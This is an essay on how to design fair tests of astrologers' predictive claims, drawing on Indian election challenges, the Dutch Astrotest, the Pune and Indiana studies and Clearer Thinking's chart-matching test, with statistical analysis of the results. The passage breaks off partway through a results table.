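A well-worded prediction makes a claim testable but does not show that the claim is true. People without skill can also make definite predictions, and theorists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some tests that seem able to expose ignorance.

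### Election challenges in India

Indian rationalists have put precise questions to astrologers at several general elections. The Hans India's *Rationalist Challenges Astrologers* describes the ninth challenge from Narendra Nayak, who in 2024 offered one million rupees for 20 correct answers. Entrants had to predict which party would win the majority, how many seats each of 13 parties would win, and how many votes each of six named candidates would get. Nayak allowed a 5% margin of error on the numbers, refused alternative answers, and required entrants to state their method.

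This is much better than asking for a general forecast, but it still has faults. The first question had no right answer as worded, because no party won a majority in 2024. The BJP won the most seats and governed with allies. The newspaper also gives two deadlines for entries, 1 June and 4 June. Finally, a 5% margin allows an error of 15 seats for a party that wins 300, but requires an exact prediction for a party that wins three.

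Nayak's 2019 challenge received 59 entries on time, according to Deccan Herald's *Astrologers fail again in accurately predicting results*. Nobody won, but that alone is weak evidence against the entrants, because someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. Such a person would average 18 correct answers, whereas the best entrants got seven and more than 25 got none. One entrant estimated Rahul Gandhi's vote at 700,000, and the count was 706,000. An astrologer could advertise that answer alone if nobody had recorded the others.

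In the same year the Maharashtra Andhashraddha Nirmulan Samiti, a group that campaigns against superstition, offered 2.1 million rupees for correct answers to 25 election questions. No astrologer entered, so none can be said to have failed. Avinash Patil of the group told DNA, in *No astrologer took up our challenge*, that they may have feared exposure. That may be true, but the group had said openly that it wanted to expose them, which gave even an honest astrologer a reason to stay away. The Caravan's *Predict the election results and win Rs 21 Lakh* reported that for an earlier election the group had also required a deposit of 5,000 rupees, which entrants would lose if they scored below 50%.

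### Common excuses and how to prevent them

Kelly lists the ways astrologers deal with bad results, the simplest of which is to ignore them. The astrologer Robert Hand said people should take positive results seriously "but negative results not so seriously". Other excuses are more specific, and some would be reasonable if the astrologer raised them in time.

An astrologer may object that the birth time was wrong. Birth times often are wrong, so the agreement should state how accurate they must be and which records are acceptable. The astrologer can then inspect the records and reject doubtful cases before seeing any results. It is useful to set the standard at whatever the astrologer accepts from paying clients. Indian astrologers, for example, routinely rely on the time that parents remember. Some demands for accuracy would make it impossible for anyone to cast a correct chart. Narlikar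 quotes a self-described authority, Raj Baldev, as saying that even a million billionth of a second "makes a lot of difference".

Another excuse is that the test used the wrong one of astrology's many schools. Kelly and Saklofske (2024) note in *An In-depth Philosophical Critique of Contemporary Western Astrology* that one German school does without houses entirely, and astrologers also disagree about which asteroids and hypothetical planets to include. Claimants should therefore name the zodiac, the house system and the other factors in advance, or cast the charts themselves. The drawback for the critic is that a failure then counts only against the system the claimant named.

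Astrologers also blame a hostile setting, as the societies in Pune did when they learned that sceptics had collected the data. They can ask for a neutral person to hold the answers. If the test takes place in a room, the organisers can begin with a rehearsal. The astrologer reads the chart of someone whose history is already known, then confirms that the conditions are suitable. If the astrologer is content with the rehearsal but fails once the answers are hidden, the room is unlikely to be the reason. Nayak's entrants worked at home and sent in their answers, so they had little reason to blame the setting.

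The hardest excuse to prevent is that the prediction came true only in the person's mind. In 1925 the leading British astrologer Charles Carter wrote that the planets indicate changes in our bodies and "external affairs" as well as our minds. Many astrologers have since retreated from this claim. Kelly quotes the American astrologer Glenn Perry, who says the birth chart shifts attention from predicting outcomes to interpreting what they mean for a person's "inner life". Metaphor gives astrologers even more freedom to claim success, because it can make almost any two lives seem similar. According to one introduction to astrology, Sigmund Freud and the polar explorer Robert Peary were born within minutes of each other, and it is fitting that Freud discovered the unconscious and Peary the North Pole.

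To prevent this, the organisers should ask what the client, or someone who knows the client well, would notice if the reading were right. If they would notice nothing, the astrologer has stopped claiming to predict, which some astrologers are happy to do. In *Astrology and Truth*, Phillipson (2020) discusses the view that astrology is a form of divination and that scientific tests may be the wrong way to judge it. An astrologer who holds this view consistently, and sells no forecasts, has no predictive claim to prove. But Kelly and Saklofske complain that astrologers often switch between calling their work a science, an art and a form of divination, depending on whether someone is examining it, so the agreement should specify which it is.

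Pollsters, like astrologers, sometimes explain their failures afterwards. After exit polls misjudged the Indian election of 2024, the pollster Pradeep Gupta said on television that Dalit voters had kept quiet about their choice and that voters in West Bengal had given unreliable answers. Newslaundry's *‘Silence of Dalits’, ‘unreliable’ answers* (2024) reports that the presenters did not accept this. Gupta may still have been right. A pollster can check whether one group refuses to answer more often than others, correct for it, and see whether the next poll is more accurate. Kuhn found this kind of work missing from astrology. An explanation offered after a failure can be a good reason for a second test, but the first result should stand.

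### A test of sun signs

A critic can also get the wording wrong by testing a claim that the astrologer never made. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and studies on reasoning, asked 308 Americans for their sun sign and 37 facts about their lives, including income, education, criminal convictions, number of close friends and satisfaction with work (*Can astrological sun signs (or zodiac signs) predict facts about people's lives?*, 2024). For each fact, the analysts used data from some of the participants to fit a formula that predicted the fact from sun sign, then tested the formula on the others. None of the 37 formulas did better than predicting the average value for everyone.

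The analysts repeated the analysis with randomly assigned signs and got almost the same result, except that one fact seemed predictable by chance. They also replaced sun signs with scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. These predicted 22 of the 37 facts to some degree, so many of the facts were predictable. But with only about 26 people per sign, the study could not detect small effects. If being a Pisces made people 3% more likely to have deep emotional connections, for instance, the study would have missed it.

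Some astrologers protested that the test was unfair, because professionals read the whole chart and regard the sun sign as a small part of it. Clearer Thinking conceded in *We're launching a scientific test of astrology and anyone can participate* that this was "absolutely correct". Thagard had similarly called it "most unfair" in 1978 to judge astrology by newspaper horoscopes. *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, a defence of astrology, objects that some other tests ask astrologers to identify murderers or suicides from their charts, which is not part of current Western practice.

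The study is still a fair test of what many people believe. In a poll that Clearer Thinking cites, 32% of American adults agreed with the main claim of sun-sign astrology. Also, not every astrologer can make the objection. Charles Harvey, who disliked newspaper forecasts but defended character sketches by sun sign, admitted in 1982 that there was no evidence for the signs yet. In 1994 he still expected "more sensitive and imaginative tests" to confirm them. The psychologist Jan van Rooij has pointed out that if the sun sign has any influence of its own, 100 people with the sun in Aries should have something in common, whatever else is in their charts. An astrologer who thinks this influence is small can accept the study's result, but should then say how small it is.

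Clearer Thinking responded by recruiting six astrologers to help design a test of the whole chart, which became Greenberg and Ferretti's matching test. Many of the astrologers the organisers consulted said a skilled practitioner should be able to pick a person's real chart from a set that included decoys. Others said this was not possible, so a poor score does not contradict them.

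## Building a task that only the claimed skill can solve

A test of astrologers who say they can match charts with people needs a task on which only that ability would help. People who know no astrology can score well if organisers let ordinary clues through, and an astrologer's failure means little if nobody could solve the task.

A Dutch test of astrology shows most of the decisions involved. In May 1994 the newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* ran an article by Martin Boot, a former astrologer, who argued that astrologers cannot predict. An astrologer wrote a rebuttal. Rob Nanninga of the Skepsis Foundation, a sceptics' organisation, offered to settle the matter with a test and put up 5,000 guilders for anyone who could match seven people's natal charts with questionnaires from the same people. Nanninga (1996) described the result in *The Astrotest*.

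### Sorting, choosing or matching

The simplest task is to sort people into two groups. In the 1980s Geoffrey Dean, a chemist and former astrologer, gave 45 astrologers the charts of 60 very introverted and 60 very extraverted people and asked which were which. Guessing would get about half right, and the astrologers averaged 50.2%. In the Pune test, astrologers sorted charts into those of bright schoolchildren and those of pupils at special schools for the mentally handicapped. Sorting is quick, so each astrologer can judge many charts. But it reduces a person to one trait, and many astrologers say they need to know more than that.

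If astrologers instead pick each person's real chart from among decoys, as in Clearer Thinking's test of the whole chart, the organisers can describe each person at length. The questions are also independent, so one mistake does not cause another. The drawback is that an astrologer has to study 60 charts to answer 12 questions with five charts each.

Nanninga had the astrologers match all seven charts with seven questionnaires, so each chart was also a decoy for the other six people. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to pair them, so a guesser had a 1 in 5,040 chance of winning. Nanninga admitted at most 50 astrologers to protect the prize money. If all 50 had guessed, the chance of having to pay anyone would have been about 1%.

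A guesser has a one in seven chance of matching each chart correctly, so gets one right on average. The average is the same for a set of any size, because with 23 charts, for example, the chance for each is one in 23. Of people who guess on seven charts, 37% get none right, 37% get one, 18% get two and 8% get three or more. An astrologer who matches a questionnaire to the wrong chart must get at least one other match wrong too, so nobody can get exactly six right.

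Forty-four astrologers finished the Astrotest. They averaged 0.75 correct matches, and guessing would average one, a difference small enough to be luck. Half of them had no correct matches and the best had three. Among 44 guessers, three or four would usually do at least that well.

### How different the people should be

*Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (Dean and Kelly, 2003) reports that Dean gave a standard personality questionnaire to 1,198 people and kept only those with scores in the top and bottom fifteenths, whereas psychologists usually keep the top and bottom thirds. This made the contrast between people as strong as possible. If a chart contains anything about extraversion, it should be easiest to see in such people.

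*Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, which defends astrology, objects that extreme scorers are untypical. Some may have filled in the form as a joke, and others may present themselves as the opposite of what they are, which Jungian psychologists call the shadow. A few joke responses would affect the result only slightly. If most of the extreme extraverts had really been introverts, the astrologers should have scored well below 50%, but they scored almost exactly 50%. A better objection is that no astrologer had claimed to see in a chart the specific trait this questionnaire measures. But 86 astrologers in a separate survey had rated extraversion as easy to see in a chart, although they may have meant something slightly different by the word.

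The seven people whose charts were used in the Astrotest were a varied group, including a biologist, a hotel owner who cooked, a medical secretary and a meditation trainer. Their charts were more alike, because all seven were born between June 1957 and August 1959. Uranus, which takes seven years to cross a sign, was in Leo for everyone. Nanninga sent the participants a follow-up questionnaire, and ten of the 22 who replied complained about this similarity. He answered that he could not mix the ages because the questionnaires contained so much that would reveal a person's age. That is a good reason to use people whose slow planets match, but he could still have chosen people whose faster planets were more spread out. For example, two of the seven had the sun in Virgo and two had it in Aquarius.

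The Indiana test in McGrew and McFall (1990), *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, ran into the same conflict. The astrologers wanted people of at least 30, because they thought younger ones would not yet have the mature personality that the chart describes. McGrew and McFall recruited only people aged 30 or 31, so that nobody could match photographs to birth dates by age. Afterwards an officer of the astrologers' federation called it a big mistake to use such young people, saying they were born under a conjunction of Saturn and Neptune that had produced many "lost souls". The federation had seen the design but perhaps had not thought about these birth years. Organisers could show the birth dates, without names, to a few astrologers who are not taking part, and ask whether the charts differ enough.

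### What the practitioners receive

Astrologers had complained that personality scores told them too little about a person, so Nanninga asked the participants what they wanted to know. Those who sent questions suggested about ten each. He condensed these into a list of 25, on subjects such as education, hobbies, health and religion, and added the dates of important events and 24 multiple-choice questions about personality. Eight experienced astrologers looked at the draft and had no major objections, though one proposed some questions about family background, which Nanninga included.

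McGrew and McFall set no limits on what the astrologers could ask for. The astrologers' 61-question questionnaire covered pet peeves, favourite colours and the dates of deaths in the family, and they wanted photographs to judge "astrological body types".

Thirteen of Nanninga's 22 respondents still complained afterwards that they had been given too little information, although nearly all the participants had asked for less than they received. Nine suspected that some of the answers were untrue.

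The astrologers' choices are enough to check the complaint about untrue answers. If astrologers read charts by a common method, they should mostly match a given chart to the same questionnaire, even if the person who filled it in was lying. There were 49 possible pairs of chart and questionnaire, so if the 44 astrologers had chosen at random, about six would have chosen each pair on average. Twelve chose the most popular pair, which is about as many as random choice would produce for the highest of 49. Lying cannot explain this lack of agreement, but too little information or a mixture of astrological schools could.

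The birth data need as much care as the questionnaires. Nanninga started with people born in 1948, but the president of a society of Dutch astrologers pointed out that registrars at that time often rounded birth times to the half hour. He switched to people born around 1958 and got their birth certificates. He then replaced four people whose ascendant, the sign rising over the eastern horizon at birth, was so close to a boundary that a five-minute error would have changed it. These precautions made it hard for an astrologer who failed to blame inaccurate birth times.

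### Keeping out other clues

Age is the most persistent source of leakage in matching tests, because every birth date reveals it. In Dean's test, younger people tended to score higher on extraversion and neuroticism, the two traits the astrologers had to judge. Dean and Kelly tried a simple rule that needs no astrology, classing everyone over 35 as introverted and calm and everyone else as extraverted and emotional. By their figures, this rule was right about 57% of the time, which was better than the astrologers did with the same birth dates.

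The Pune test leaked more information, through the subjects' ages. Narlikar notes that about half of the handicapped group were older than the bright teenagers. Someone who noticed this could have been right about 75% of the time by calling the older people handicapped and everyone else bright. A team from an astrological institution evidently did not notice, since it judged all 200 charts and got 102 right.

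Organisers can restrict the ages, as Nanninga did, or work out how well a person could do from the birth year alone and require astrologers to beat that. McGrew and McFall restricted the ages, then tested the restriction by asking ten students to rank the 23 people from youngest to oldest by their photographs. No student put more than three in the right place, and four were needed to beat chance.

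A questionnaire usually reveals the person's sex, so the birth data should not include it. Region is harder to hide because astrologers need the birthplace to draw the chart, and the Astrotest listed it. Three of the seven people came from Groningen and the others from four different towns, so a remark about growing up in Amsterdam could have identified one of them. McGrew and McFall removed anything connected with the time or place of birth from their files, which was necessary in only four cases. Organisers could also choose people who were all born in the same city.

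A less obvious leak is people's knowledge of their own sun sign. Two studies in 1978 reported that extraversion varied with sun sign as astrologers expect. According to Dean and Kelly, the pattern disappeared in later studies of people who knew no astrology. Apparently some people who had read that their sign was outgoing had come to describe themselves that way. An astrologer given such a description could pick the right chart by its sun sign, even if the chart had no influence on the person beyond what they had read about their sign.

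Sun-sign clues also spoil tests in which clients try to pick out their own reading. *Overviews*, a chapter in the survey *Understanding Astrology* by Dean and several colleagues, compares such tests. Clients did well when the readings named or described their sun sign, but no better than chance in the 13 tests without such clues.

It is best not to tell volunteers what is being tested until they have described themselves. McGrew and McFall advertised free vocational testing and said they needed birth times for a study of mothers' daily rhythms, but two of the 23 volunteers still suspected astrology. Asking for facts, such as wedding dates, also helps, because people may adjust their self-image to suit their sign but are unlikely to have chosen their wedding date to suit it.

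Whatever precautions they take, the organisers should let people who know no astrology try the task. Nanninga asked a few sceptics to look for hidden clues in his material. One of them matched three of the seven, which a guesser does about one time in 12, so he was not concerned. McGrew and McFall tested one such person, a graduate student in clinical psychology, who matched three of the 23 charts, as many as the best of their six astrologers. However, a test on so few people can only detect clues that help a lot. Dean's check was better because he recruited 45 people, as many as he had astrologers, to make the same judgements without charts. They were right about 51% of the time.

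The birthplaces on Nanninga's list might have cast doubt on a winning entry, because they could have helped someone without the claimed skill. But such clues normally raise scores, so they don't explain why nobody won.

### Who holds the answers

Dean once leaked the answers in his own test of astrologers. *Overviews* describes how he projected charts on a screen, read two descriptions aloud and asked the astrologers to choose between them. Dean knew the answers, and he tended to lower his eyes and voice at the correct description, as if trying to hide it. A student of cold reading noticed this from the back of the room and got 72% right. The 17 astrologers tested before Dean changed his wording averaged 56%, and the 22 tested afterwards averaged 52%. The four-point difference could be luck, but double-blind sessions would have ruled out cues from Dean.

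The organisers of the Pune test kept it double-blind by giving the coded charts to Sudhakar Kunte, a professor of statistics. Kunte died in an accident in 2011, and because of the way he had secured the data, Narlikar and the others could not go back to check, for example, whether the astrologers had agreed with one another. Leaving a sealed copy with a second person would have avoided this problem.

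Nanninga had collected the birth certificates himself and presumably knew the answers. He had little opportunity to reveal them, since he sent out the material and left the astrologers to work on it for ten weeks. The weak point was that he let each participant ask one more question after studying the charts, though only one participant did. Someone who does not know the answers should handle such questions.

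### Tasks that nobody could do

McGrew and McFall criticised Carlson's test for the opposite fault. The astrologers failed to pick a volunteer's personality profile from three, but the volunteers could not pick out their own profiles either. The volunteers' failure had nothing to do with astrology, so the astrologers may have failed for the same reason, perhaps because the profiles were hard to understand.

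A positive control checks whether someone can recognise the right answer by a known means. For the Astrotest, the organisers could have removed the obvious identifying details from the seven questionnaires and asked a close friend of each person to find the right one. If the friends had failed, the descriptions would have been too vague for anyone to use, but if they had succeeded, the astrologers could have blamed their own failure only on the charts or their reading of them. Neither Nanninga nor McGrew and McFall reported a check like this, although a friend could probably have recognised someone from a list of their job, hobbies and wedding date.

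Dean's introverts and extraverts meet this standard fairly well. *Overviews* reports a correlation of 0.56 between scores on the questionnaire he used and ratings by the people themselves or by others who know them, so the scores reflect something that acquaintances can see. The rule based on age is also a modest positive control, because it shows that someone with a little relevant information could beat chance on these same people.

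Researchers can also plant a signal and check that their test detects it. Dean took data on 2,101 people born in London in one week of March 1958, on average less than five minutes apart, and compared each person with the next one born. If astrology works, neighbours in this list should be very alike. Across 110 measurements, such as IQ, height and anxiety, the average correlation between neighbours was practically zero. Dean then altered the data so that every 25th person was a copy of the next, and the correlation rose to 0.036, close to the 0.04 that this should add. The method could therefore have detected even a small resemblance. Dean's critic complains that Dean has never published the study in full, which is a reason for caution about the result, but planting a signal is still a good idea. In a matching test, the organisers could include a few questions that anyone can answer by ordinary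 reasoning and score them separately. A practitioner who gets those wrong has probably not read the material.

Organisers should also ask practitioners how well they think they have done before giving them the results. Of the 36 people who answered this question in the Astrotest, half thought they had matched all seven correctly, and only six expected fewer than four correct matches. McGrew and McFall's astrologers gave their matches an average confidence of 73.5%. Such confidence shows that the astrologers did not find the task impossible while they were doing it. It is not a positive control, however, because people often feel sure of wrong answers, and in McGrew and McFall's test the confident matches were right hardly more often than the others.

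Seven of Nanninga's respondents concluded that astrology works only in actual practice. McGrew and McFall argued that practice is harder than their test, because an astrologer with a client has to find the one right description among countless possible ones, whereas the astrologers they tested had only 23 to choose from. This is a good argument if the astrologer gets the description from the chart, but if some of it comes from cold reading, practice is easier than the test.

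### Many judges and few people

In the most famous success in this field, the American psychologist and astrologer Vernon Clark reported in 1961 that 20 astrologers had averaged 72% on ten pairs of charts. One chart in each pair belonged to a person with a high IQ and the other to a person with cerebral palsy. In 1975 another researcher, Joseph, gave 23 astrologers a similar task with ten people of high IQ and ten who were severely mentally handicapped. They averaged 53%.

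In Clark's test, twenty astrologers made 200 judgements and got 144 right. The result looks overwhelming if the judgements are treated as separate coin tosses, because chance would then produce a score this high less than once in a billion attempts.

However, the judgements were not independent, because all 20 astrologers looked at the same ten pairs. If they had all learned from the same textbook that a certain position of Mercury indicates a poor intellect, they would have given the same answer to each pair, and asking 20 of them would have been no better than asking one. One person who is guessing gets seven or more out of ten right 17% of the time.

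Real astrologers agree only partly. Let *a* be their agreement, from 0 if they answer independently to 1 if they always give the same answer. With *m* judges and *n* pairs, the average score of people who know nothing typically misses 50% by about

50 × √[(*a* + (1 − *a*)/*m*) ÷ *n*] percentage points.

(This is the standard deviation, so about a third of tests will miss by more.) Dean and Kelly reviewed 25 studies and put astrologers' average agreement at about 0.1, which gives these figures:

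| Judges | 10 pairs | 40 pairs | 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

With ten pairs, going from 20 judges to 1,000 only reduces the typical error from 6 points to 5, whereas going from ten pairs to 40 halves it. More judges average out individual whims, but not the luck of which ten pairs the organisers chose, because every judge faces the same ones. *Overviews* illustrates this by dividing Dean's tests of 120 charts into tests of ten charts each. Scores on the small tests varied widely, although the full tests had come out very close to chance.

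Narlikar says that the sampling error with ten cases is more than enough to explain both Clark's result and Joseph's. Joseph's 53% is close to chance, but Clark's 72% is 22 points above it. If Clark's astrologers agreed completely with one another, that gap is only 1.4 times the typical error, and luck could easily explain it. If they agreed as little as astrologers usually do, it is almost four times the typical error, and luck alone is a poor explanation. A leak might then be responsible, though a critic would have to say what it was. Selection probably contributed too, since *Overviews* counts 70 matching tests since 1950 and people remember the most impressive. Joseph's test is still good evidence against a dependable skill of this size, because astrologers who could get 72% on such pairs would seldom average as little as 53%.

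The Astrotest had the same imbalance, with 44 astrologers but only seven people to match to charts. Most of the astrologers claimed they could match all or nearly all of the charts, and the test is strong evidence against that claim. It is much weaker evidence on whether they had a slight ability, because they might have done better with another seven people.

Adding people to a test makes more work for the practitioners. Each of the Indiana astrologers spent between 12 and 24 hours on 23 charts, and few would volunteer for 200. The Pune organisers kept the task manageable by giving each astrologer 40 charts drawn at random from their 200, while the overall result did not depend on the peculiarities of a few people.

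## Recruiting practitioners and checking their qualifications

A well-designed test is not much use if the losing side can say that the wrong people took it. In Open's *The Scientific Case against Astrology*, Narlikar recalls that leading astrologers commonly dismissed the Pune test by saying that the participants were incompetent. Organisers can prepare for this objection by deciding in advance where to look for practitioners, whom to admit, and how to record those who refuse or drop out.

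### The Pune test

Narlikar first wanted to test whether astrologers could tell successful marriages from failed ones. In his memoir of the test, *A Memorable Experimental Campaign with Dr Narendra Dabholkar* (published under the spelling Naralikar), he explains that many unhappy couples never divorce, so it was hard to say which marriages had succeeded. Dabholkar, whose anti-superstition group collected the data, suggested comparing bright and mentally handicapped children instead.

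On 12 May 2008 the organisers held a press conference and invited practising astrologers to judge 40 charts each. Anyone who got 28 right would pass. Almost all the local and regional newspapers reported it, and about 150 astrologers telephoned. The organisers asked them to write in with their experience, their method and a stamped envelope. Fifty-one astrologers asked for charts, and 27 sent back their judgements. The other 24 gave no reason for dropping out. Meanwhile, the Maharashtra Astrological Society had urged astrologers to boycott the test. The organisers also offered all 200 charts to about a dozen astrological organisations. Two showed interest, and one sent in answers.

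Fifteen of the 27 astrologers were hobbyists and eight were professionals, and they had 14 years of experience on average. Their average score was 17.25 out of 40. The highest was 24, two astrologers scored 22, and nobody else scored above 20. The institution scored 102 out of 200, which also fell short of the 117 or 118 it needed (the organisers' accounts differ).

Guessers would average 20, so the astrologers' average of 17.25 was worse than chance. Narlikar mistakenly writes that the shortfall is well within the margin of 3.16 needed for statistical significance. That figure is √(40 × ½ × ½), the standard deviation of a single guesser's score. The average of 27 guessers varies much less, typically by 3.16 ÷ √27 = 0.61, so 17.25 is about four and a half standard errors below 20. The individual scores are odd too, since about 12 of 27 guessers should get more than 20 right, and only three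 astrologers did. The abstract of the original paper, which Deepak R (2011) posted as *A statistical test of astrology*, understates the shortfall by calling the success rate "marginally less" than coin tossing.

Part of the explanation may be that several astrologers judged each chart. They made 1,080 judgements of only 200 charts, or about five per chart. If they agreed with one another as much as astrologers usually do, the standard error rises from 0.61 to about 0.75, which still leaves a large gap.

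Undecided answers probably matter more. One professional called 37 children intelligent and left three undecided, and Narlikar gives the professional's score as 17 correct, apparently out of 40. A guesser who leaves three charts undecided will average 18.5 correct instead of 20. If all the astrologers left three undecided, the remaining gap would be less than two standard errors, and an average of five or six undecided charts would remove it. Narlikar does not give the total number of undecided answers.

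The children's ages could also have contributed. Saturn stays in a sign for about two and a half years, so an astrologer who considered one of its positions harmful might have misjudged many children born in the same period.

If the astrologers had chosen the wrong group for most charts, a defender of astrology could reasonably argue that they knew something, because reversing their answers would make most of them correct. But reversing an undecided answer doesn't make it correct. Organisers can avoid this problem by requiring an answer for every chart.

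Narlikar answered the charge of incompetence in his memoir by writing that all 51 astrologers had given details of long experience, and that an association of astrologers had also failed. Neither reply is very strong, because 24 of the 51 never sent in answers, and one association's failure is weak evidence about the dozen or so he invited. It would be better to point out that the participants had practised for 14 years on average, and to ask the critics what standard these participants had failed to meet.

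### Where to find practitioners

An open call like Narlikar's is one of several ways to recruit practitioners. Each method draws different respondents, and so is likely to distort the result differently.

| Route | Who tends to take part | Who tends to be missing | Likely effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Hobbyists and curious people | Busy professionals, and people who distrust the organisers | Too low, if training matters |
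| Nomination by a professional body | Established practitioners | Outsiders and rivals of the body | Too high for practitioners in general, if the body can recognise skill |
| Prize challenge | Very confident people, and people with no reputation to lose | Well-known practitioners, and people who claim only a slight ability | Hard to predict |
| Self-declaration | Anyone who says they can do it | Modest practitioners | Too low, if many overrate themselves |
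| Consulting practitioners as a client | Whoever sells readings | Practitioners who do not take clients | Little distortion from volunteering |

An open call can attract people who practise something other than what is being tested. *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology* mentions a matching test for which Rudolf Smit recruited eight astrologers over the internet, most of whom turned out to use Chinese astrology.

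Recruiting by nomination takes more work. Before the Indiana Federation of Astrologers would help McGrew and McFall, a well-known numerologist had to vouch for McGrew, and the federation cast his horoscope to check that he was sincere. It then nominated six astrologers it considered to have superior ability. All six had earned money from astrology, one had published two books on it, and another had written a syndicated column. Carlson also relied on nominated astrologers. However, a test with only six people, like McGrew and McFall's, can easily miss a rare talent.

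But nomination makes it much harder to complain about the participants afterwards. The federation criticised other parts of the test, but calling its own nominees incompetent would have meant admitting that it could not recognise a competent astrologer.

Prizes have had mixed success in attracting astrologers. More than 70 people were willing to take part in Nanninga's Astrotest. Dean and Kelly report that in 1927 thousands of astrologers tried to win $1,000, then about a year's wages, by describing three people from their birth data. They contradicted one another and nobody succeeded. But few astrologers applied for the prize offered by the American magician James Randi. According to the website Astrology and Science, most applicants were dowsers, who claim to find water or other hidden things with a rod. Randi required applicants to state what they could do and what they would accept as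 failure, and most were unable to do this.

A prize for a near-perfect score is also unattractive to an honest astrologer who claims only a slight ability, so organisers who want to test modest claims should pay people for taking part.

Rakesh Anand, an Indian critic of astrology, did not rely on volunteers. According to Narlikar, he prepared the horoscopes of 24 celebrities and nine friends, changed the names, and got 101 astrologers across northern India to predict the subjects' lives. The astrologers saw no political career in George Bush's chart and no great wealth in Bill Gates's. Astrologers who do not know about a test cannot boycott it, but they have not agreed to its terms either, and an organiser who collects free-form predictions can easily remember only the worst ones. Deceiving astrologers about the reason for a consultation also needs some justification.

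### Who counts as qualified

Organisers can use a qualification check to find people who have the skill, or people whom other practitioners accept as colleagues. Most checks are much better at finding accepted colleagues. This shows whether the sample represents the profession, but organisers should not assume that it also selects for accuracy.

Researchers can start by checking practitioners' training. All four astrologers in *Prediction of Mental Illness Using Indian Astrology* (Bhandary, Sharma and Tharoor, 2018) had a degree in Indian astrology, at least five years of practice, and publications. One astrologer told the researchers that students receive the degree only when their interpretations are consistently accurate. The degree may not be a reliable test of skill, however, because students often work as apprentices to the instructor, and an instructor who already knows the client's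 history can judge their interpretations too generously.

The researchers gave the four astrologers the birth data of 150 people, half of whom had a mental illness. The astrologers correctly judged whether a person had ever been ill in 117 cases (78%), and whether the person was ill at the time in 122 (81%). Guessing would produce about 75 correct answers, give or take six, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

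The researchers call the findings tentative, partly because the astrologers disagreed. All four judged the same ten charts. If two astrologers are each right 80% of the time, independently, they should agree on about 68% of charts. That gives a kappa of about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The actual kappa was 0.27 for whether a person had ever been ill, which is close, but −0.11 for current illness. Both figures are inconclusive because they come from only ten charts.

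Knowing each person's birthplace may also have helped the astrologers. The researchers suggest that the patients may have come from a wider area than the healthy volunteers, but they did not try the task on people who know no astrology, so they could not tell how much knowing the birthplace helps. This is the best result for astrologers chosen by their credentials, and it is worth repeating with lay judges and with patients and volunteers from the same towns.

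Membership of a society is easier to check than training, but it shows only that the society accepted the person. Years of practice are better evidence of skill in some professions than in others. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, note that weather forecasters improve with experience because they soon learn whether they were right. Astrologers mostly learn whether their clients were pleased. The 45 astrologers whom Dean tested on introverts and extraverts had practised for an average of ten years and still scored at chance.

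Burgman and colleagues also tested peer esteem, using scientists and other professionals instead of astrologers. They ran six workshops on subjects such as public health, weeds and frogs, with 123 experts in all. After brief introductions, the participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on factual questions in their field. They then answered between five and ten such questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

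Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the average ratings from their peers, even though some participants had only heard each other speak for about a minute. Peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. On the first round of questions, people with higher ratings did slightly worse in two workshops and somewhat better in the other four, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

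Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a moderate relationship between peer ratings and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The average of the six correlations, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in the expected direction, which means peer ratings account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Burgman has since said, in Pursuit's *harnessing the power of experts*, that all five groups in a US intelligence project on forecasting found that experience, publications, memberships and status did not predict performance.

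If peer esteem is a poor guide to accuracy even among these experts, who did know things about their fields, it is unlikely to be a good one among astrologers, who seldom see each other's predictions scored. Nomination is still worthwhile because it commits the profession to the people it nominates.

Researchers can also ask practitioners how well they expect to do. The answers show whether practitioners accept the task as one they can perform, but not whether they are right. Greenberg and Ferretti asked astrologers how often their readings were accurate, and the answers were not significantly related to the astrologers' scores.

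A preliminary performance test is the only check that measures the skill directly. Suppose the organisers use 12 questions with five charts each and admit anyone who gets at least five right. About 81% of people with a true hit rate of 50% will qualify, but so will 7% of guessers. The organisers must use new questions in the main test and leave the preliminary scores out of the result. Otherwise they will count the luck that got people admitted as evidence of skill. The preliminary test must also be open to everyone on the same terms, and organisers should report how many people failed it.

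### The Clearer Thinking test

Greenberg and Ferretti combined an open call, direct invitations, a prize and self-declaration. They wrote to dozens of well-known astrologers, advertised to more than 200,000 newsletter subscribers, and posted in popular astrology groups on Facebook. The administrators of the two largest astrology forums on Reddit would not let them post. Clearer Thinking announced that only the first 200 participants would be eligible for the $1,000 prize.

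Six astrologers advised on the test and suggested what to ask the 12 volunteers. Participants saw 50 pieces of information about each volunteer. The five charts in each question had the same birth year but different sun and moon signs.

In total, 328 people took the test. Of these, 156 had never practised astrology, so their scores would not show how well astrologers perform. Another 20 had some experience but did not expect to get at least three answers right, the lowest score above the chance average of 2.4. Greenberg and Ferretti left out these 20 because it would be unfair to hold people to a claim they had not made. Excluding both groups left 152 astrologers.

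The astrologers averaged 2.49 right answers out of 12 (just under 21%), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.29 to 2.70. None got more than five right. An average of about 23% would have been enough to rule out pure guessing.

| Self-rated experience | Number of astrologers | Average they thought they got right | Average they got right | Agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 22% |
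| Experienced amateur | 47 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Expert, but not world-class | 10 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 21% |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 28% |

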